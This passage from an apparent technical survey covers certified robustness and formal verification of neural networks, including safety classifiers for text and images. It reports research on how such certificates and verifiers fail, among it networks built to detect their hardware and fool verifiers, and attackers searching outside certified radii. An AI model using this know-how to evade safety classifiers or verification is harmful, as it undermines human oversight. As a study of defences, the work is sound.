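| Network | Permitted change | Highest confidence in the dataset | Smallest δ lies between | Time in minutes |
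|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | up to 0.05 per pixel | 30% | 23% and 44% | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | up to 0.1 per pixel | 30% | 49% and 59% | 166 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | rotation by 10 degrees | 30% | 80% and 81% | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | up to 0.05 per pixel | 42% | 25% and 25% | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | up to 0.05 per pixel | 46% | 30% and 59% | 178 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | black 5-by-5 square in a corner | 43% | 15% and 18% | 26 |

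In the second and third rows, the guarantee starts well above the highest confidence of any image in the dataset, so although it holds over the whole input space, it covers practically no handwritten digits. A better solver would not change this much, because the lower ends of these ranges are also above 30%. The failing inputs exist, though they may look nothing like digits. Across all the experiments, the proved bound averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset, so even where the guarantee covers real images, it often covers only those the network classifies most confidently.

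### Tracking the difference between two inputs

Larger networks require looser bounds. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) bounds how much a network's output can change when each input value changes by at most a given amount. It also uses two copies of the network, but adds a variable for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron.

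One of their examples is a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂) ).

Suppose each input may change by 0.1. If we bound the two copies separately, each output can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, so the outputs could differ by as much as 1.5. Tracking the difference between the copies gives a much tighter bound. Each sum inside the inner ReLUs changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the difference between the two inner ReLUs changes by at most 0.3, and the output also changes by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2.

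This calculation amounts to multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants for ℓ∞ distance. Wang and colleagues improve on it by solving small optimization problems that also account for the neurons' ranges. They compared their method with two exact ones, the verifier Reluplex and a mixed-integer program. The last network below classifies handwritten digits, and the others predict the fuel consumption of cars.

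| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Tracking differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 seconds | 1 second |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 seconds |
| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 hours |

Where the exact answer was available, the new bounds were 13% to 40% too high. For the largest network and changes of 2/255 per pixel, the two reported outputs can change by at most 1.521 and 1.175. If one class's score leads the other's by more than the sum of these bounds, 2.696, the other class can't overtake it. Attacks on images in the dataset changed the outputs by 0.519 and 0.407, so the true limits could be anywhere between those values and the bounds.

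A guarantee over the whole input space needs no refusals if the output is a quantity instead of a label, because a quantity can change gradually across the space. Wang and colleagues apply such a guarantee to a simulated car that follows another car and estimates the distance from camera images. A separate analysis showed that the controller is safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They proved that changes of 2/255 per colour value can alter the estimate by at most 0.0568 for any image within fixed limits on each value. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, which is below the safety limit. But 0.0730 is only the largest error they saw in their dataset, and a new image could exceed it, so the car's safety does not rest on the proof alone.

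Athavale and colleagues combine tracked differences with a confidence threshold. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into numbers that add up to 1. In the stricter version of their property, no input with confidence above the threshold may have a neighbour with a different label. In the weaker, symmetric version, this rule applies only when the neighbour's confidence is also above the threshold.

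Suppose a classifier gives input x a score of x for one class and 0 for the other. Confidence is above 0.75 when x is above 1.1 or below −1.1, so confident inputs with different labels are more than 2.2 apart. The symmetric property therefore holds at a radius of 1.5. The stricter property fails because 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.4, which gets the other label with low confidence. If an operator rejects every prediction at or below the confidence threshold, the symmetric property is exactly global robustness as Leino and colleagues define it.

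The TwoSafe program checked a 500-ReLU network that recognizes activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor readings. The check covered the whole range of every input. For changes of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.6, the program proved the stricter property in 1.4 seconds. For changes of 0.01, it proved the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.9 in about 11 seconds and found a counterexample at 0.6. An earlier method for the same kind of property had handled only 15 ReLUs.

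Softmax thresholds are hard to compare between networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label the same but makes almost every prediction more confident, so many more inputs pass a threshold of 0.9. The guarantee is informative only alongside the share of real inputs that pass the threshold.

### Guarantees from a random sample

These verifiers handle at most a few thousand neurons. Sampling can be used on larger networks, but it can easily miss the worst inputs. For the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen proved that changes of up to 0.05 per pixel can still alter the label at confidence levels up to 25%. A search based on 70,000 images from the dataset found failures only up to 12%, and random inputs gave an average of 1.4%.

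In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs independently from the data distribution. For each one, they record the network's confidence and the input's distance to the nearest input with a different label, which a verification program or an attack supplies. They prove a guarantee of this form: with probability at least 99%, for every confidence level κ and radius ρ, if the sample contains no input with confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, then fewer than 1% of all inputs with confidence of at least κ have a distance below ρ.

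The proof treats each input as a point in a plane, with confidence on one axis and distance on the other.

1. For given κ and ρ, the counterexamples fill one corner of the plane, where confidence is at least κ and distance is below ρ.
2. A large enough random sample has, with high probability, at least one point in every such corner whose probability is at least q.
3. If the sample has no point in a corner, that corner therefore has a probability below q.
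4. If inputs with confidence of at least κ have a total probability of at least m, the share of counterexamples among them is below q/m. The same sample shows up to which κ this condition holds.

With q = 0.01%, m = 1% and a 1% chance of error, the method needs 989,534 inputs. With q = 0.25% and m = 5%, it needs 31,635, but the final bound rises from 1% to 5%. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or of its inputs, because the method maps every input to a point in the same plane. If κ and ρ were fixed in advance, about 46,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough to show that q is below 0.01%. The method needs the larger sample because its guarantee covers all values of κ and ρ together.

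The word "probably" is needed because the sample may be unrepresentative, in which case the whole statement can be false. A larger sample makes this less likely. Even if the sample is good, there may be counterexamples, so the guarantee is only "approximate". If counterexamples are limited to 1%, a million confident inputs could include almost 10,000 that are not robust at the stated radius. The guarantee does not identify these inputs, and an attacker can search for them.

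The guarantee also depends on the distribution. Blohm and colleagues prove a version for samples from a slightly different distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions, the limit becomes

(q + Λ) / (m − Λ).

With q = 0.01% and m = 1%, a 0.1% difference between the two distributions raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and a 0.5% difference raises it above 100%, where it no longer rules anything out. Attackers send a safety classifier inputs that ordinary users hardly ever send, so the difference could be close to 100%.

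Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. They did not have a million fresh images, so they added random noise to validation images. They checked the resulting limits on 10,000 test images, which were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs. They attribute most of the 19 failures to validation images that did not represent the test data well.

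The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Verification software supplied the distances in 80 runs, of which 78 were consistent. The other 150 runs used an attack, and 133 were consistent. An attack can miss the nearest input with a different label, so the distances in those runs may be too large. The guarantee then limits only how often that attack succeeds within the radius, and a better attack might succeed more often.

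### Aircraft collision avoidance

Networks with few inputs offer the best chance of exact results over a meaningful domain. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs for different manoeuvres. Cutting each of the five input ranges into 100 parts gives 10 billion cells, whereas cutting the range of each of the 561 sensor readings in half gives about 10^169.

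However, the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty, since TwoSafe needed far more time for ACAS Xu than for the sensor network. At changes of 0.001, it proved the stricter property in 182 seconds for a confidence threshold of 0.99 and in 6,742 seconds for 0.7. At 0.6 it reached the two-hour time limit, although it proved the symmetric property in 6,914 seconds. The ACAS Xu network is deeper, and the sensor network's developers trained theirs with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier.

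These proofs also cover only part of the domain. After scaling, two of the five inputs span intervals of length 1, but the other three span intervals of length 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. The resulting box covers less than 0.1% of the scaled input space. A proof for every situation an aircraft might encounter would have to cover many such boxes.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, set 230 problems about how much the outputs of ACAS Xu networks can change when the inputs change by up to 0.1, using regions from the original ACAS Xu benchmark. An existing program that tracks differences solved 42 in a single pass. Their program, SABRE, splits each remaining problem into cases according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. It solved another 67 and left 121 unsolved after seven minutes each. The usual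 method, which splits on whether single neurons are on or off, solved at most 12 of the problems that the first program could not solve.

For images, "global" means something much narrower in this work. Fukuda and colleagues check pairs of images inside a box around one starting image, where each value differs from the original by at most 12/256. For CIFAR-10, such a box takes up about 10^−3158 of the volume of the input space.

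### Why exact verification is hard

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complete verifiers scale badly because they take exponential time. They decide whether a given region contains an input that violates a given property, which is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed counterexample is quick, and it is among the hardest problems in NP because a ReLU network can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem.

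In the puzzle 3-SAT, each of several letters is either true or false, and the task is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". One can turn any such list into a network:

1. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. For each clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). This is 1 if the three terms add up to at least 1, and less than 1 otherwise.
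3. For each letter, the network computes a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1.
4. The score is the sum of the clause values, minus the number of clauses, minus the sum of the distances. It is never above zero, and it equals zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

Suppose the network labels an input harmful when its score is zero and acceptable when its score is negative. The point whose coordinates are all 0.5 is acceptable, and it is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

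Checking pairs of inputs is not in a harder complexity class than checking single inputs, because a proposed pair can also be checked quickly, but there are many more cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on/off combinations for one input and up to 2^600 (about 10^181) for a pair.

No algorithm can verify every ReLU network exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP, which remains an open question.

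NP-completeness alone does not show that verification requires exponential time. But a subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would need about 10^301 steps for n = 1,000,000.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and developers don't have to build the networks that are hardest to verify. The sensor network was easy to verify partly because of how its developers trained it. Leino and colleagues likewise train a network so that a simple Lipschitz bound is enough to certify most of the inputs they care about, and the classifier refuses to classify inputs for which the bound is too loose.

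## Certified accuracy on test sets and what it leaves out

Developers usually judge a certification method by its certified accuracy on a test set. For small images, this figure has risen considerably since 2021. It is easy to overestimate what it shows, because a certified label can be wrong and a certificate covers only one narrow kind of change.

### The best published figures

The table below gives recent results for the three families of methods. The Lipschitz figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes networks of up to two billion parameters. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained networks with a mixture of interval bounds and attacks, then certified them with a tighter verifier. The smoothing figures for CIFAR-10 come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified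 Robustness* (2026) and use ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) obtained the older smoothing figure for ImageNet in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying.

| Method | Images | Norm and radius | Equal change to every colour value, in brightness steps | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
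|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, 0.5 | 0.04 | at least 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, 3 | 0.25 | at least 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Smoothing (2022) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.33 | at least 71% | 71% |
| Interval-type training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Interval-type training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.65 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
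| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 1.9 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.09 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 0.66 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

"At least" marks a lower limit that follows from the certified accuracy, since the classifier also labels correctly every input that counts towards certified accuracy. The fourth column shows how far an attacker could move every colour value at once in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph without leaving the certified region. A radius of 36/255 covers changing 1,296 of the photograph's 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each.

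The results in this column can also be roughly compared across norms. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains every change of up to 1.9 steps per value, so the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy for such changes is at least 55.8%. Interval-type training reaches 65.1% for changes of almost the same size, but its ordinary accuracy is 13.5 points lower.

The ℓ1 figures for smoothing warrant some caution. They fall by only 8 points as the radius grows sixfold, whereas an earlier method with uniform noise fell from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a formula that treats the network as linear near the input. Real networks are not linear, so the result is a proof only if the formula also accounts for the error from this approximation.

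Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so the two ImageNet results in the last rows come from different networks. No single network has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen unevenly. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues reached 58.4% in 2021. In a later comparison by Hu and colleagues, the best earlier network reached 70.6% without extra data, and their own reached 73.2% under the same conditions. The rise to 81.7% also required a larger network and extra training images from a diffusion model. Without those images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255.

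At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, interval-type training has hardly improved. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training reaches 35.3% certified accuracy, half a point less than their new method. SortNet, a Lipschitz network with a special architecture, still leads with 40.4%. The largest dataset in the comparison was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. On this dataset, the new method reached 28.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and 40.1% ordinary accuracy.

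### Why the other images have no certificate

Melis and colleagues also attacked their networks, so the test images can be divided by what went wrong. The "teacher" in the table is a network trained only against attacks. The "student" learned from such a teacher and from interval bounds.

| CIFAR-10 network | Wrong label | Right label, but an attack changes it | Neither attack nor proof succeeds | Certified |
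|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, radius 2/255 | 11.3% | 16.3% | about 72% | about 0% |
| Student, radius 2/255 | 20.8% | 10.8% | 3.3% | 65.1% |
| Student, radius 8/255 | 46.3% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 35.8% |

A perfect verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points at the smaller radius and 0.9 at the larger one. Almost all the images that fail certification are ones that the network misclassifies, either as they are or under attack. The teacher resists attack on more images than the student does, but the verifier can prove hardly any of that resistance. The teacher's certified accuracy of about 0% is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. If the verifier could certify 20% of all images, it would still fail on all ten in a random sample about 11% of the time.

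### What verification programs can settle

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests the programs that produce such proofs. For each problem, a program receives a network, a set of inputs and a property, and must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Melis and colleagues used, won in 2025 and again in July 2026. In 2026 it finished ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT among thirteen programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

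*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the competition's results for each set of problems. The table shows a selection.

| Problems | Number | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image networks, TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
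| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controllers, over their whole range of states | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3-SAT puzzles written as networks | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The organizers of the benchmarks in the first three rows had removed problems that a simpler method could already prove, so those rows are not certified accuracies. The transformers are also very small, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Language models have thousands of times as many parameters, so we can infer little from these results about exact verification of a guardrail built on one. The controllers come closest to a guarantee over a whole input space, but they have only two to six inputs.

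Verifiers also make mistakes. One benchmark had 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" was wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, returned 12 proofs, and CORA, another verifier, returned 18. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the verifier NNV returned 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN returned 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 problems, so at least 19 received both answers. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

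### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a certificate's existence does not reveal whether someone has tampered with the input, because the certificate can belong to a wrong label. In their example, a constant classifier has a vote share of 0.75 everywhere, so with noise of σ = 0.5 the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.34 at every input. A labelled test set exposes such a classifier, but an operator who sees only the certificates would not detect the problem.

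Researchers have also built inputs that are both misclassified and certified.

Certified accuracy lumps together inputs with wrong labels and inputs without certificates, so the published figures give only an upper limit on the share of certified labels that are wrong. The interval-type network in the table mislabels 20.8% of CIFAR-10 images and certifies the correct label for 65.1% at a radius of 2/255. If all the wrong labels were also certified, they would make up 24% of all certified labels (20.8 out of 85.9). The same calculation at radius 36/255 gives upper limits of 8% for the Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 and 51% on ImageNet.

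The true shares are probably much lower, since a wrong label often wins by a small margin and then has a small certified radius. Cullen and colleagues discuss the same tendency for tampered inputs but call it a heuristic without theoretical backing. They conclude that an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This seems too strict for ordinary inputs. An operator with a labelled test set can count the errors among certified inputs, and if those errors are rare, a certificate is evidence that the classifier has labelled a similar input correctly. That evidence may not hold for an attacker's inputs, which need not resemble the test set.

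Certificates may even help attackers. Cullen and colleagues point out that the label cannot change within a certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can search only outside it. They recommend that operators show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### When the radius is too large

A certificate can also be harmful when the original label is right. If the true class changes somewhere inside the certified region, the classifier's constant label is wrong for part of it, but the input still counts as a success when certified accuracy is calculated.

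Certified accuracy on a test set can rank a flawed classifier above a perfect one. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, harm begins at 0.5, and the test set consists of 0.45 (acceptable) and 0.9 (harmful). At a required radius of 0.1, a perfect classifier with its threshold at 0.5 gets a certificate only at 0.9, so its certified accuracy is 50%. A classifier with its threshold at 0.6 gets certificates at both inputs and scores 100%, although it labels every harmful input from 0.5 up to 0.6 as acceptable.

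Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a classifier with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits by no more than 0.4 per pixel, aiming to change which digit a person would see, and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, and the second figure is about as good as guessing. In many of the cases where they disagreed, the certificate guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original prediction even though people now saw a different digit.

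A radius of 0.4 is very large for such images. A white stroke can darken to 0.6 while the black background brightens to 0.4, which removes four fifths of the contrast. At 0.5, a perturbation can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust at two images with different labels.

The radii in the table of recent results are much smaller. Differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 differ by several times the usual attack radius, so a change of 2/255 or 8/255 seems unlikely to alter what a photograph shows. The natural remedy is to choose a radius within which the true class does not change, and a smaller one for classes that lie close together. For prompts, no such radius may exist, since a single edit can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

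### Changes outside the norm ball

A certified region can also be too small to include changes that preserve meaning, such as the rotations and translations that Cullen and colleagues give as examples. Moving a picture by one pixel changes nothing that a person cares about, but it can change almost every number in the input. If a typical colour value changes by 0.05, the ℓ2 distance for a CIFAR-10 image is about 2.8, more than six times the largest ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 in the table. In the extreme case of alternating black and white columns, every value changes by 1 and the distance is 55.

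Verifiers can handle some of these changes if they are described as a range of values for each pixel. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a camera that moves in a room. It gives the lowest and highest value that the movement can produce at each pixel, and the verifier checks every image within these limits. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 problems and found counterexamples to 5. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

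In another benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a digit and feeds them to the classifier, so the verifier only has to consider the few numbers that control the slant. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, 65 of them with proofs. These proofs cover the distortions that the generating network produces, which may differ from those that occur in practice.

The safeNLP benchmark is meant to cover rephrasing of text. Its designers took sentences from two datasets, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. They altered characters and words, had a language model rephrase whole sentences, and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The region to verify is the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems within the 20-second limit for each, but proved only 433 and found counterexamples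 to the other 647.

Neither result transfers directly to sentences. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample is a point in the box that no sentence may produce. The networks are also small, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and the proofs do not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

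Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. The order of operations therefore matters:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Suppose a verifier adds the numbers in the second order and obtains the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. If the deployed program adds them in the first order, it outputs 0, outside the proved bounds.

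Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, whose bounds contain the exact output, from practically sound ones, whose bounds contain the output of the deployed program. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

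These networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most when an operator receives a network from someone else. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small and can change a label only where the top two scores are almost equal. Such cases occurred at VNN-COMP in 2025, where the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice. They counted 62 incorrect results when they required an exact violation and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, mainly because the tolerance made more counterexamples valid, which refuted more claimed proofs. Of the 495, 437 came from one program that relies on sampling and whose "proofs" are not really proofs. For the other programs together, the number rose from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

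In 2026 the organizers fixed the software version and accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if it violated the property exactly in that environment. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but the verdict for an input very close to a boundary can still differ on another system.

Rounding can also affect the certified radius. The Lipschitz certificates of Hu and colleagues rely on matrices that preserve length exactly. The matrices drift slightly during training, and the program corrects them after each pass through the data. A 32-block network uses 96 such matrix multiplications. If each one stretched its input by up to 0.1%, the overall Lipschitz constant could be 10% higher than assumed, and certified radii could be 10% too large.

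An operator can guard against small rounding errors by requiring a gap between the top two scores that is too wide for rounding to close. Proving that the gap is wide enough requires a bound on the rounding error for the hardware and software in use, including every order in which a parallel processor might add numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation than ordinary verification.

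### Whether certificates promise too much

A defender of certification can reply that most of these complaints are about claims nobody made. Certificates were meant as bounds on small perturbations, the papers state their norm and radius, and a certificate that rules out one family of attacks is useful even if others remain. Cullen and colleagues consider this reply and agree that partial protection is useful. They object that words such as "guarantee" lead people to expect more, and that an operator who trusts a certificate may neglect other defences. They call the likely result "security theater".

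They also consider the view that certification is still basic research for technical readers, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that people without a technical background will eventually rely on certified systems and may misread the guarantees. Both views are predictions about how people will behave, and they offer no measurements of whether operators who use certificates become less careful. Whichever prediction is right, they recommend that anyone who presents a certificate state the kind of attack, the size of the change and the data to which it applies.

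## Certification experiments on text and image-text safety classifiers

For an image classifier, a developer can state the permitted change as a distance between the pixel values of two images. Text has no equally good measure, so researchers who certify text classifiers must first decide which changes count as small. They have tried changes to a classifier's activations, word edits, appended tokens, and changes to an image accompanying the text.

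### Why edit distance is a poor guide to meaning

One edit can reverse a text's meaning. Paraphrases pose the opposite problem, because they can keep the meaning while changing every word, and a larger certified radius does not solve it. For example, "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "What kinds of fungi can a person consume without harm?" share no words, so they are ten word edits apart (six substitutions and four insertions).

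A certificate of radius 10 around the first question would include the second, along with every other text of up to ten words, because ten edits can turn a six-word question into any of them. The classifier would have to give all requests of that length the same label, whether or not they were harmful.

### Boxes around harmful activations

Kezins and colleagues avoid edit distance by verifying only the last step of a classifier. This step takes the vector of activations x that the network has computed from the prompt and outputs the score σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. They draw a box around the activations of known harmful prompts and check whether the classifier would flag every point in the box.

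If coordinate i ranges from l_i to u_i, the lowest value of w·x + b in the box is

z_min = b + the sum over all i of min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i).

The coordinates of a box vary independently, so the worst point takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative. The classifier flags the whole box exactly when σ(z_min) is above τ. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates.

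Suppose there are two activations, z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and τ = 0.5, so the classifier flags a prompt when z is positive. It flags these four harmful prompts:

| Activations | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (1.9, 2.1) | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| (2.1, 1.9) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| (3, 3) | 2.5 | 0.92 |

An axis-aligned box around the four prompts spans 1 to 3 in both coordinates. The score is lowest at the corner (1, 3), where z = 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The box therefore fails certification, although none of the four prompts is near that corner.

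To reduce this problem, Kezins and colleagues rotate the box to follow the directions in which the data vary most. Here the main direction is the diagonal. With u = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/2, the formula becomes z = u + 3v − 0.5. In the rotated box, u ranges from 1 to 3 and v from −0.1 to 0.1, so z_min = 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The lowest score in the box is therefore 0.55, so the box passes.

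If we add a fifth harmful prompt at (1, 1.8), where z is −0.3, the classifier misses it, so any region that contains it fails. If the classifier flags every prompt, it also flags every weighted average of their activations, because z is linear. The smallest convex region around the prompts therefore passes exactly when the classifier flags all of them. A box also has corners outside that region, which can only make it harder to certify.

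### Results for three toxicity classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of toxic statements. For each classifier they tried a single box and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. All six arrangements contained a counterexample at both thresholds they tested. They give one result per arrangement, so some of the smaller boxes may have passed.

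The single boxes were bound to fail because the lowest scores among the 10,000 harmful records were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. One of the missed records is a list of sexist remarks about wives and women drivers, followed by an irrelevant reply about news articles. Kezins and colleagues cite such records as evidence that the failures are real and not a side effect of drawing boxes. They are right about the single boxes, but this also means that running the classifiers on the 10,000 records is enough to find failures, and it shows which texts were missed. The box check would have added more if a box had passed, because the guarantee would have covered all the points between the records.

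Boxes also become much looser as the number of activations grows. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them. If each ranges from −1 to 1, every weight is 1/64, and b is zero, then z is nearly always between −2 and 2 at a random point in the box, but it is −64 at the worst corner.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also computed a probabilistic coverage. They fitted one or more Gaussian distributions to the harmful activations and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The table shows this share for the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error and for a lower one that catches all 100 harmful test records. For Llama the two thresholds are the same. The counts of flagged records follow from the published precision and recall.

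| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records flagged, of 100 | Benign records flagged, of 100 | Probabilistic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT reaches 100% only at a threshold of 0.13, which blocks most benign records. The 100% describes the fitted distribution, since at least one real harmful record scored 0.070, below the threshold.

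The fit also seems poor for Llama. If 20% of harmful records scored below 0.80, the chance that none of 100 test records would score that low is about two in ten billion. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to use Gaussians that ignore correlations between activations, which may explain the mismatch. The calculation depends only on the distribution of z, so counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would estimate the same share without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

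Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the final layer, so it would not establish where the rest of the network sends a new prompt. In a test with held-out records, Llama's single box contained only 23% of the harmful ones, and the smaller boxes together contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained many benign records, which a classifier that flagged the whole box would block. Kinds of harm absent from the sample, such as help with weapons or self-harm, have no region. If a box fails, the counterexample need not correspond to any prompt.

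When a prompt arrives, the operator can compute its score directly and doesn't need to know whether the prompt lies in a certified box. The method is therefore useful mainly for auditing a classifier before deployment.

### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to word edits if the noise consists of deletions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes each word of a text with probability p, classifies thousands of these shortened copies with a language model, and returns the most common label. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions.

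For two labels, a fixed p and an attacker who substitutes r words, the argument runs as follows.

1. Delete words at the same random positions from the original text and the altered one.
2. With probability p^r, this removes all r substituted words. The two shortened copies are then identical and get the same label.
3. The labels can therefore differ in at most a share 1 − p^r of cases, so a label with vote share μ keeps at least μ − 1 + p^r.
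4. The label keeps its majority if p^r is above 1.5 − μ.

A label with 99% of the vote survives six substitutions when p = 0.9 but none when p = 0.5. The limit at p = 0.9 is six because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48.

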